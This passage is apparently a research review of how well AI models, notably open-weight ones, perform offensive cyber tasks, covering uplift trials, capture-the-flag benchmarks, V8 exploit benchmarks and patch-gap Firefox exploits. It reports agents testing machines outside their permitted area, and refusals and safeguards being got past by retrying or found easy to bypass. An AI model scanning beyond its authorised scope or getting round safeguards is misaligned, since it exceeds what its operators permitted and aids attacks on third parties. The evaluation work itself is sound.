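The re-test also has weaknesses. Researchers operated the agent, and a true novice might have had trouble installing it or noticing that it was stuck. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use another model's earlier progress on a target, so at least one run did not start from scratch and was cheaper and faster than it should have been. The targets had no active defenders. The models were also closed, so an attacker with downloaded weights would get the same result only if an open model performed as well. But these weaknesses don't come close to explaining why an agent needed less than an hour to solve a challenge that people almost never solved in eight.

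The earlier result may still correctly measure what people gained from chatbots in late 2025. But it is no longer a good guide to what a beginner can do with AI, because the beginner can hand over the whole task. However, RAND changed two things at once by using models that were newer and could run commands themselves. To see how much the ability to run commands matters, researchers need to give people and agents the same models.

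Tang, Janis and colleagues came close to doing this in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). They held a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 17 new challenges, and 41 of the 95 competitors joined their study. These participants could consult a chat assistant that used three Claude models. The researchers also ran four agents using the same three models. The best agent, running Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours, at a cost of about $95. That score would have placed it second among the human teams.

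The chat logs help explain why people got less out of the same models. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, participants typically returned the output 23 seconds later, and they rejected fewer than 1 percent of its suggestions. Many were just copying text between the model and the computer, which an agent does faster and without leaving things out. Others asked vague questions, or kept asking for a new answer until they gave up.

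The comparison wasn't strict, because the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge and some of their human rivals were not in the study. The model also mattered a great deal. With the weaker Haiku 3.5, the best agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100. The chat window alone therefore cannot explain Llama 3's poor results in 2024. When Wan and colleagues let that model run commands on its own, it never exploited its target.

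Agents also differ widely from one another. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* compared agents with ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. According to that 2025 study, a purpose-built agent called ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals, while the existing agents Codex and CyAgent did worse than most of them. A trial in which people type questions into a chatbot tests only one way of using a model, and by 2026 that way was no longer the most effective.

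### A trial with a recent DeepSeek model

There appears to be no published trial in which people attacked systems with a model from 2025 or 2026 whose weights are confirmed to be public. The closest is *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It is unclear whether that model's weights are public. DeepSeek has published the weights of earlier models, and *OverServe* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, ran the previous version, V4-Flash, locally but used V4.1-Flash through a hosted service.

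Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and paired them by how much they had. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use the DeepSeek model through Claude Code, which also works with other companies' models, while the other could not use any language model. The researchers chose DeepSeek partly because it seldom refused requests on safety grounds during authorised testing. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network with one zone exposed to the internet and three internal zones behind a firewall. The researchers also ran DeepSeek in Claude Code once without a human.

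| | With the model | Without a model | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66.0 | 26.8 | 76 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested machines outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the model had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, a highly significant result. The trial was smaller than Meta's, but the difference was large enough to detect. With 20 people per group and 15 percent reaching an internal machine without the model, a trial can reliably detect a rise to about 55 percent, and Yu and colleagues observed 65 percent. The increase of 50 percentage points is relative to working without a language model, so it doesn't show how much the model helps compared with an older open one.

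The figure may not hold elsewhere, mainly because the experiment used only one test network. Of the 13 people who got inside with the model's help, 12 used the same entry point. If the researchers had left out that weakness, the advantage might have been far smaller. Two people without a model broke in through a different device, which nobody using the model managed to do. The highest score, 158, also came from someone working without a model.

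The agent on its own found more weaknesses than the average person in either group, but it kept working on one web application and never got past the exposed zone. One tester attacking the same application saw that progress had stalled and sent the model to another target, which led into the internal network. This is some evidence that people contribute judgement about where to look, but it is only one run, and another might have gone differently. RAND's challenges had set goals, so its agent had less need to choose among many targets.

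People using the model also took 505 actions against machines they had no permission to test, compared with eight in the other group. Four participants accounted for 87 percent of these. A criminal would not care about permission, but careless scanning can reveal an intruder on a monitored network.

### Who gains more, novices or experts?

Meta and RAND both estimated larger gains for their less skilled participants, although neither established a significant difference between the groups. Che and colleagues report the same pattern among people who did tasks both with and without AI-written code. On average, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Some of this improvement could be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without help.

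*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports different results from Hack The Box, which held a three-day contest for 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. AI sometimes helped lower-performing teams solve more challenges, but those using it were 12.5 percent slower than comparable teams without it and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The largest advantage from AI was 3.89 times, for mid-level participants on medium-difficulty challenges. Among the top 5 percent of teams, those with AI solved challenges at 1.7 times the rate of those without.

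Nobody randomly assigned teams to use an agent, so these numbers don't measure uplift. Teams that brought an agent may have been more skilled, better funded or keener to win. The company also appears to have sorted teams by their contest results, so a team could count as "elite" partly because its AI had worked well. The account of weak teams getting stuck is more useful than the multipliers, because Tang and colleagues also saw beginners get stuck after giving the model too little information and then following its unproductive suggestions.

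Tang and colleagues also found that skill with AI is distinct from skill at hacking. Of the participants who reported little of either, 85 percent solved at most one challenge. Of those who reported knowing little about hacking but having a lot of practice with AI, 64 percent had middling or high scores. One participant with no experience in any area of the contest kept asking the assistant to explain things, solved several challenges and came second among the complete beginners. The groups were small and people rated their own skill, but the distinction between the two skills may be why trials that ask only about hacking experience get such mixed results.

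Task difficulty probably also explains some of the disagreement, since experts have little room to improve on easy machines and nearly everyone failed RAND's harder chains. An agent that does the work itself can get novices past much of that difficulty. The trial by Yu and colleagues cannot show how much it helps them, because its large gains went to people who already knew how to attack a network. Only one person in each group of 20 was in the lowest of its four experience grades, and even that grade required practical testing experience.

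## How well do open models solve capture-the-flag challenges?

Capture-the-flag tests have no human participant. An agent gets a puzzle, a computer and a budget, and it either finds the hidden flag or fails. In 2024, the best open-weight models solved three of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a widely used public set. By July 2026, the best solved about 86 percent. Bigger budgets and better agent programs probably explain part of that rise. The best closed models still have a large lead on harder challenges.

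### How a test runs

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes its challenges from four professional competitions held from 2022 to 2024. The agent works inside a container, a sealed environment that behaves like a separate computer. The container runs Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools. Any target, such as a website, runs in a second container that the agent can reach only through the network. The agent gets a short description of the goal and some files, which can include the website's code, with a dummy flag where the live site has the real one.

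The model issues one command per round and sees its output, until the agent submits an answer or reaches its limit. In the main 2024 tests, the agent had one attempt of at most 15 rounds, and the model could see only its last three replies and their results. A short program compares the submitted string with the correct flag, so scoring requires no human judgment.

Budgets have grown since then, and evaluators measure them in different units. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) usually stopped an attempt once it had cost $2.10. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allows a million "weighted" tokens, which its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines as all output tokens plus 23 percent of unique input tokens and 2 percent of total input tokens. The 2 percent adds up because an agent rereads its history before every command. An agent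 that writes 500,000 tokens, receives a million new ones and reads 13.5 million in total has used up the budget. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt is therefore not necessarily more generous than CAISI's.

### One challenge, stage by stage

MOTP, one of the Cybench challenges, is a website that asks for a password and a one-time code. The agent has the site's source code and has to notice that the files contain a working username and password. It also has to find a programming error in the part that checks the one-time code, and work out what kind of input would get past the check. It then has to use both discoveries against the live site to read the flag. The first human team to solve the challenge took 52 minutes.

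None of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved the MOTP challenge unaided. The researchers also ran a guided version that split the challenge into five questions. GPT-4o answered four correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. In the other, it named the wrong file as the location of the error, but the next question revealed the correct one. GPT-4o therefore scored 0 percent for unaided success, 80 percent for steps completed and 100 percent for reaching the flag with guidance.

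Partial credit helps distinguish a model that almost succeeds from one that never gets started, but it can make an attack look closer to success than it is. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), agents attacked ten machines from Hack The Box, and whenever an agent failed a step, the evaluators gave it the correct result so that it could continue. Four open models completed between 41 and 54 percent of the steps on average, but none of them fully broke into any of the machines.

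### Attempts and difficulty

The simplest score is the success rate, the share of attempts that end with the right flag. With several attempts per challenge, evaluators can instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a challenge has an independent probability *p* of success, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a challenge one time in five has a pass@1 of 20 percent and a pass@5 of 67 percent. Evaluators don't know *p*, but after *n* attempts with *c* successes they can estimate pass@k for any *k* up to *n*:

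$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all failed. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 percent.

Evaluators have to do this calculation for each challenge and then average the results, because models with the same overall success rate can have different pass@5 scores. Suppose two models each succeed in 20 percent of their attempts at ten challenges. One always solves the same two and never the others, so its pass@5 is still 20 percent. The other has a one in five chance at every challenge, so its pass@5 is 67 percent. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar difference when they gave two closed models three attempts instead of one and counted the best. GPT-4o's score rose from 12.5 to 17.5 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed at 17.5.

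Tests also use different values of *k*. *CTFusion* (2026), which enters agents in live competitions, normally counts the best of three attempts, while Meta counts the best of ten.

Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve a challenge during the competition. In Cybench, it ranges from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First-solve time is more objective than the points that organisers assign in advance, but it reflects only the fastest team. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest of the four competitions had 4,493 teams, so a challenge with a first-solve time of ten minutes could easily take an ordinary professional an hour.

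Challenges that are harder for people aren't always harder for models. Three of the four open models in Meta's report solved one in eight of Cybench's hard challenges but a smaller share of the medium ones.

### The first results, in 2024

The time the first human team took to solve a challenge predicted the 2024 results well. Without guidance, no model solved a challenge that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, and no open model solved one that had taken more than nine.

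| Model | Weights | Challenges solved unaided, out of 40 | Steps completed in the guided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 7 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 5 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 4 | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 3 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 3 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 2 | 8.2% |

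Each model attempted each of the 40 challenges once, so the differences in the third column are too small to rank most of the models. The results on the steps separate them better. On the steps, the two Llama models and Mixtral were well behind the best closed models, though two of the three did better than Gemini.

Open models did even worse in another test from the same year. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) collected 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition and gave each model five attempts per challenge. Llama 3 and a smaller Mixtral model solved none. GPT-4 solved ten, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved eight each.

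Shao and colleagues present the zeros as a sign of the difficulties that open models face, but the agent program may have caused some of the failures. Llama 3 70B solved two of Cybench's professional challenges in a single attempt, so it is odd that Llama 3 failed 200 university-level ones with five attempts at each. The GPT models had built-in support for calling tools and Claude had partial support, but the researchers had to translate tool calls into a text format for the open models. They also classed every failure by the open models as a wrong answer, whereas the closed models failed in several ways, such as giving up or running out of rounds. This uniformity could mean that the open models had trouble with the format before their hacking skill was tested.

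*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) tested models on 15 original challenges based on attack techniques from MITRE's matrix, and tried several formats for models to mark their commands. Changing only this format moved GPT-4o's completion rate by 24.7 percentage points, more than the gap between the best and worst models on Cybench.

3CB ran each model at least ten times per set-up and used the best set-up for each challenge. Llama 3.1 405B scored 69 percent, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4o and 75 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen 2 72B, a smaller open model, scored 47 percent.

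Llama 3.1 405B scored 92 percent as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 3CB but only 43 percent as high on Cybench. Part of the reason is that 3CB mostly tests one technique at a time, while many Cybench challenges require several discoveries in a row. When several models can do most of the tasks in a set, their scores are close together. The other part is the set-up, because a test with one fixed format partly measures how well each model suits that format, while choosing the best of several formats gives every model a fairer chance. Refusals also affected the rankings, since o1-preview was among the better models on Cybench but did poorly on 3CB because of its safety filters.

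### Open models on Cybench since 2025

Scores on Cybench rose quickly after 2024. The table combines the original results with those from CAISI (late 2025) and Kassianik and colleagues (mid-2026). The three teams used different agent programs and budgets, so the fairest comparison is between an open model and the best closed model in the same test.

| Open model | Year of test | Score | Best closed model in the same test |
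|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 7.5% | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 16.7% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2025 | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | 49.5% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 73.5% | 94.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 86.3% | 94.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 86.4% | 94.1% (GPT-5.5) |

The order of the open models still depended on the test. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 9.5 points behind gpt-oss on Cybench but 8.3 points ahead on CVE-Bench, where agents attack known flaws in web applications. Gpt-oss beat the closed model Claude Opus 4 on Cybench, by 49.5 to 46.9 percent, but lost to it by more than 24 points on CVE-Bench. A developer could therefore give quite different impressions of its model depending on which of the two results it reported.

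Kassianik and colleagues also show how much a score depends on the budget for each attempt. DeepSeek V4 Flash would have scored 76.1 percent if each attempt had stopped at $0.80, and it reached 86.4 percent with the full $2.10. GPT-5.5 gained less than three points from the larger budget because it had already solved most challenges cheaply. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 43.9 percent, but its limit was $0.75, so the result doesn't show that it is less capable than Flash.

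Some closed models scored badly because they refused to attempt the challenges. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4 percent. In a later run, after OpenAI verified the testers' account, it scored 87.2 percent. The two DeepSeek models refused none, so an open model could be more useful than a stronger closed one to someone without a verified account. However, GPT-5.5, also a closed model, refused only seven attempts and had the highest score of all.

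Cybench has been public since 2024, so models may recall some answers or find them on the web. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) audited four CTF sets in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* and could trace only 62 to 87 percent of recovered flags, depending on the set, to a demonstrated exploit. Cybench is also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

### Harder challenges

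CAISI built a harder set, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from 285 challenges on a platform run by Arizona State University. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70.5 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so the gap mostly reflects ability. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 31 percentage points, compared with 21 on Cybench.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reports 32 percent, the same as the small closed model GPT-5.4 mini and well below the 46 percent of Claude Opus 4.6. This figure is an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the challenges. It filled in the rest with a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each language model an ability θ and each challenge a difficulty δ:

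$$P(\text{solved}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of solving a challenge whose difficulty equals its ability. The method works well if the same challenges tend to be hard for different models, but it would give a poor estimate for a model with unusual strengths.

AISI's results were more favourable to open models. Its 70 short tasks span four levels of difficulty. Most are at the middle two, with 25 for people with one to three years of security experience and 19 for those with three to ten. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5. Each pair also performed similarly on AISI's full set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens allowed per task.

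CAISI's scores don't necessarily contradict this. GLM-5.2 scored about seven points below Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, but each score has a standard error of roughly three points, so the difference could be due to chance. AISI's set has only eight tasks at the top level, each worth 12.5 points, so it could miss a moderate gap on the hardest problems. Both institutes found that GLM-5.2 was close to the best closed models of early 2026, but neither found that it had caught up with GPT-5.5.

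### What cheap attempts buy

AISI also compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could pay for two attempts with GLM-5.2 for the price of one with Opus 4.6, or 44 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

This could make up for a lower success rate. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10 percent with two attempts and about 90 percent with 44. AISI also got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. These refusals came mainly in reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a finished program works.

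The real benefit is probably smaller. AISI's prices come from tasks that the models always solved, which need no second attempt. On harder tasks, failed attempts may run until the budget is gone and cost much more. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reasons, and 44 attempts don't help if the model lacks a necessary skill. On a company's server, dozens of failed attacks might also alert the administrators.

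A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per solved challenge, either. Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $1.45 per solved Cybench challenge, compared with $1.16 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek used an average of 145 tool calls per attempt, seven times as many as GPT-5.5. It got a high score by trying many things, which can work when tool calls are cheap and nobody is monitoring for attacks.

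### Models that run on one's own machine

The strongest open models need servers with several expensive processors. An attacker who wants to run everything on one machine has to use a smaller model, usually a compressed one. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), for example, stores each model parameter in four bits so that the model fits into less than 6 gigabytes of memory. It tests these models on challenges from picoCTF, a competition aimed at high school students.

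Somewhat larger models can solve a few professional challenges. Meta tested its Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, on Cybench with ten attempts of 15 minutes each. It solved ten of the 40 challenges, as many as Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. Llama 4 Maverick solved seven, and gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, solved 11.

Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add much risk, but the scores probably understate what all four models can do. Gpt-oss solved 27.5 percent of the challenges with ten attempts in Meta's test, while CAISI measured 49.5 percent. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes outlined a strategy without carrying it out, which may be a mild form of refusal. Meta also gave the agents only two basic tools. If a different set-up can nearly double one model's score, the set-up may also partly explain why a 32-billion-parameter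 model tied with one 15 times larger.

*Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) used a simpler test with more repetition. Six open models with 24 to about 87 billion parameters had 100 attempts each at eight challenges on a practice web shop. The repetition is useful because small models are erratic. If a model's true success rate is 30 percent, ten attempts give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, while 100 attempts reduce it to about nine.

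McGrath planned to include three smaller models, with 3, 14 and 20 billion parameters, but dropped them because they could not reliably produce tool calls. The 20-billion-parameter model was the smaller gpt-oss, which OpenAI designed to run in 16 gigabytes of memory. A more careful agent program might have made these models usable, because McGrath deliberately kept the tool descriptions minimal and expected better ones to raise scores.

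## Can open models exploit known flaws in real software?

Capture-the-flag organisers plant flaws in their challenges and make sure they are exploitable. Flaws in real products are accidental, and developers have often added defences that make them hard to exploit. In early 2024, the open-weight models in two experiments failed to exploit any known flaws. By October 2026, an open-weight model had broken into six current releases of the Firefox browser. Between those dates, researchers argued about what a success proves, because someone may already have published an exploit for a known flaw.

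### Two experiments from 2024

Fang, Kang and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, ran both experiments. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), they built test websites with 15 vulnerabilities and gave each agent five attempts per vulnerability. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 11 of them, or 73 percent, and an agent using GPT-3.5 exploited one, or 7 percent. The eight agents using open models exploited none.

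Their second study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), tested agents on 15 publicly known flaws, mostly in real software. GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of them when given the public description of the flaw. GPT-3.5 and the same eight open models again exploited none, and neither did Metasploit or ZAP, another public security-testing tool. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7 percent). It still identified the flaw a third of the time, so finding the flaw was only part of the difficulty.

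The open models included three sizes of Llama 2, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and Mixtral 8x7B. Fang and colleagues thought these models failed because they used tools incorrectly and planned badly. Problems using tools probably also contributed to Llama 3's score of zero in the New York University test. The zeros are therefore good evidence that these models were useless as hacking agents in early 2024, but they don't show how much the models could have helped a person who typed the commands.

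### Could the agent have looked up the answer?

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, disputed the second study in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He argued that working exploits for most of the flaws were public and easy to find, and the agent could search the web. It might have fetched someone else's exploit and run it, which is useful automation but doesn't require the skill to write one. Outsiders couldn't check whether it had, because Fang and colleagues kept their prompts private at OpenAI's request.

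The study does not settle whether GPT-4 worked out the exploits itself. Eleven of the flaws became public after its training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those, so it probably had not memorised the exploits, but it could still have found them through a search. GPT-4 also did much worse without the description of the flaw, but a description both explains where the flaw is and supplies words to search for. A better test would have kept the description and switched off the search.

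An attacker wouldn't care where the exploit came from, but its origin matters more for measuring uplift, since someone with a search engine and public tools could have found the same exploit. If Rohlf is right, the agent mainly saved its user the work of finding the exploit and adapting it to the target. The agent would also help little in the days after a flaw becomes public, before anyone has published an exploit.

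Kang's group later helped build CVE-Bench (2025), a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications. Each application runs in an isolated copy, and a program checks whether the attack had one of several defined effects, such as giving the agent access to protected files. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best agents exploited up to 13 percent of the flaws. The drop from 87 percent is consistent with published exploits having inflated the earlier result, but it is weak evidence because the flaws and agents were different. Automatic checking rules out false claims of success, but it doesn't show whether the agent worked out an exploit or remembered one.

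Open models did better on this benchmark than they had in 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking outscored gpt-oss in CAISI's tests, so at least one open model could exploit real web applications by late 2025.

### A ladder from crash to control

Lee and Brumley's benchmark, ExploitBench, uses a much harder target: V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages. Other browsers, such as Microsoft's Edge, use it too. Google has added defences around V8 because every web page can send it code. Google also offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw, even if the flaw is already public.

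ExploitBench contains 41 V8 flaws, all reported in 2024 or later. The agent gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it. It must write an exploit for this known flaw within 300 turns. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of money because prices vary so much between models that results under a spending limit would partly reflect those prices.

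Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. A crash is an annoyance to someone browsing the web, whereas arbitrary code execution lets an attacker run any code they like in the attacked program. ExploitBench separately grades 16 capabilities in five tiers, ranging from a crash to arbitrary code execution at the top. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model exploited to each stage in May 2026, with the top tier split in two. Each model had three runs per flaw, and Lee and Brumley counted a capability if the model achieved it in any run.

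| Stage reached | GLM 5.1 (open) | Kimi K2.6 (open) | MiniMax M2.7 (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code that contains the flaw | 38 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 13 | 16 | 6 | 27 | 37 |
| Controls memory inside V8's protected area | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Gets at memory outside that area | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Redirects what the program does next | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
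| Runs code of the attacker's choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Success in the first row means little because the agent is told where the flaw is. The open models fell behind at the next step and rarely got past it. GPT-5.5 got further, reaching arbitrary code execution on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected partners, performed far better than any model the public could use.

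More time probably wouldn't have helped the weaker models. Lee and Brumley found that these models got stuck with very different amounts of their budget left, and rarely because they had used all 300 turns. Occasional reminders to submit work and keep going raised Kimi K2.6 from zero to three flaws at the third stage but made no difference to GLM 5.1. The open models were cheap, with GLM 5.1 costing $6.49 per run compared with about $204 for Mythos Preview, but the low price is of little use if no run produces an exploit.

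The grading partly answers Rohlf. An exploit must pass three rounds in which the grader changes the values and memory locations involved, so code copied from elsewhere has to work reliably on this exact version of V8. Lee and Brumley also published the records of what the publicly available models did, so others can check them for copying. A model could still have adapted a write-up of the flaw from its training data.

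### Half a ladder, then a whole one

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives ExploitBench scores of 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and 32 percent for Kimi K3, the strongest open model as of July 2026. These scores include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 didn't reach arbitrary code execution, the benchmark's highest level, on any of the 41 flaws. The best US models, which the institutes ran with external safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20.

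Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it for security work by letting it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model only has to make a program crash through a known flaw. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can write an exploit. The most detailed independent test of exploit writing came from Japan.

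Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 2 October that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It based this on a test of GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had by then released GLM-5.3. The institute repeated the test with the newer model and published the results on 30 October, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

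GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2. The institute examined the records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three settings that controlled whether the model used its reasoning mode and whether it could see its earlier reasoning. With the new settings, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every flaw.

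| Model | Average score, out of 16 | Flaws taken to the third tier or higher | Flaws taken to the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 8.34 | 31 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 5.22 | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 3.37 | 5 | 0 |

GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the eight flaws in the top tier, and on the eighth it could redirect what the program did next. It had one attempt at each flaw, which is a stricter test than Lee and Brumley's, which took the best of three attempts.

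GLM-5.3's average score rose from 0.61 to 8.34 when the institute changed the test settings but not the model. Settings can affect scores in all these tests, but this is an extreme case. If the institute had trusted its first run, it would have reported that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is also a little unreliable, because the institute reran only the two GLM models with the new settings. However, the new settings raised GLM-5.2's score by only 0.57 points, so they don't help every model as much as they helped GLM-5.3.

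Testing the model on all 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, or about $97 for each of the seven on which it achieved code execution. In Lee and Brumley's test, Mythos Preview cost about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited, though part of the difference comes from giving it three attempts at each flaw. Both figures are small next to Google's $10,000 reward, but that reward is for an exploit against the deployed version, where Google would have fixed most of the benchmark's flaws long ago.

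The institute cautioned that it ran V8 on its own, without a real browser's other layers, such as the sandbox that confines a compromised part of the program. Code execution inside V8 doesn't by itself get an attacker past those layers or give them control of the computer. Lee and Brumley describe their V8 builds as having every deployed defence switched on, which is true of the engine but leaves out the rest of the browser. The institute also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.3 worked out its exploits or drew on published material from its training, and the grades don't prove that the submitted code used the intended flaw. It also warned that a failed test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability, and the first run with GLM-5.3 supports that warning.

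### How close is GLM-5.3 to the best closed models?

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts (12 percent), compared with 56 (about 14 percent) for Claude Mythos Preview, a gap small enough to be chance. The total is consistent with ten attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. If those were the tasks, Mythos Preview did worse than in Lee and Brumley's tests, whose results imply that it succeeded in more than a fifth of its runs. The two teams probably tested under different conditions, so the two models are best compared using only Anthropic's results.

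Anthropic has an interest in this result. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it had restricted access to Mythos Preview, arguing that such abilities were dangerous and would spread. The finding that anyone can download a nearly equal model, whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues found easy to bypass, supports that decision and makes a rival look irresponsible. Still, Anthropic gains little commercially by announcing that a cheap competitor has almost matched a model it once thought too dangerous to release.

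Other testers got similar results. Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is about 8.7 points out of 16, close to the Japanese institute's 8.34. CAISI, which published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic's, measured about 9.8 points and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. CAISI's score is higher partly because it took the best of three attempts per flaw. Z.ai wants its model to look strong, and CAISI is part of a government that sees China as a rival. But a Chinese developer, two governments and an American competitor have different interests, so they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

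The comparison depends more on which closed model is used than on who runs the test. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and had a stronger model, Mythos 5, by August. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. So GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, which began the alarm over automated exploits, but was still well behind Mythos 5.

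### Attacking Firefox before the fix arrives

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public. When its programmers fix a flaw, anyone can read the change in the published code before the next release delivers it to users. This interval is called the patch gap. A flaw in the patch gap is a one-day vulnerability that attackers can learn about from the fix before any user can install the update.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use that interval. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The agent had up to 48 hours per Firefox release and only the information available when that release came out. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

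It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per release. The full report, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), calls these "one-click" exploits, meaning that the victim has to open the attacker's page but doesn't have to download or approve anything.

This experiment is the best available answer to Rohlf's objection. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, before these Firefox versions existed, so a ready-made exploit is very unlikely to have been in the training data. The researchers also kept later information from the agent. It started from the fix and had to do the rest itself, including diagnosing crashes and giving up on approaches that failed. The target was a complete browser, with the protections that ExploitBench leaves out.

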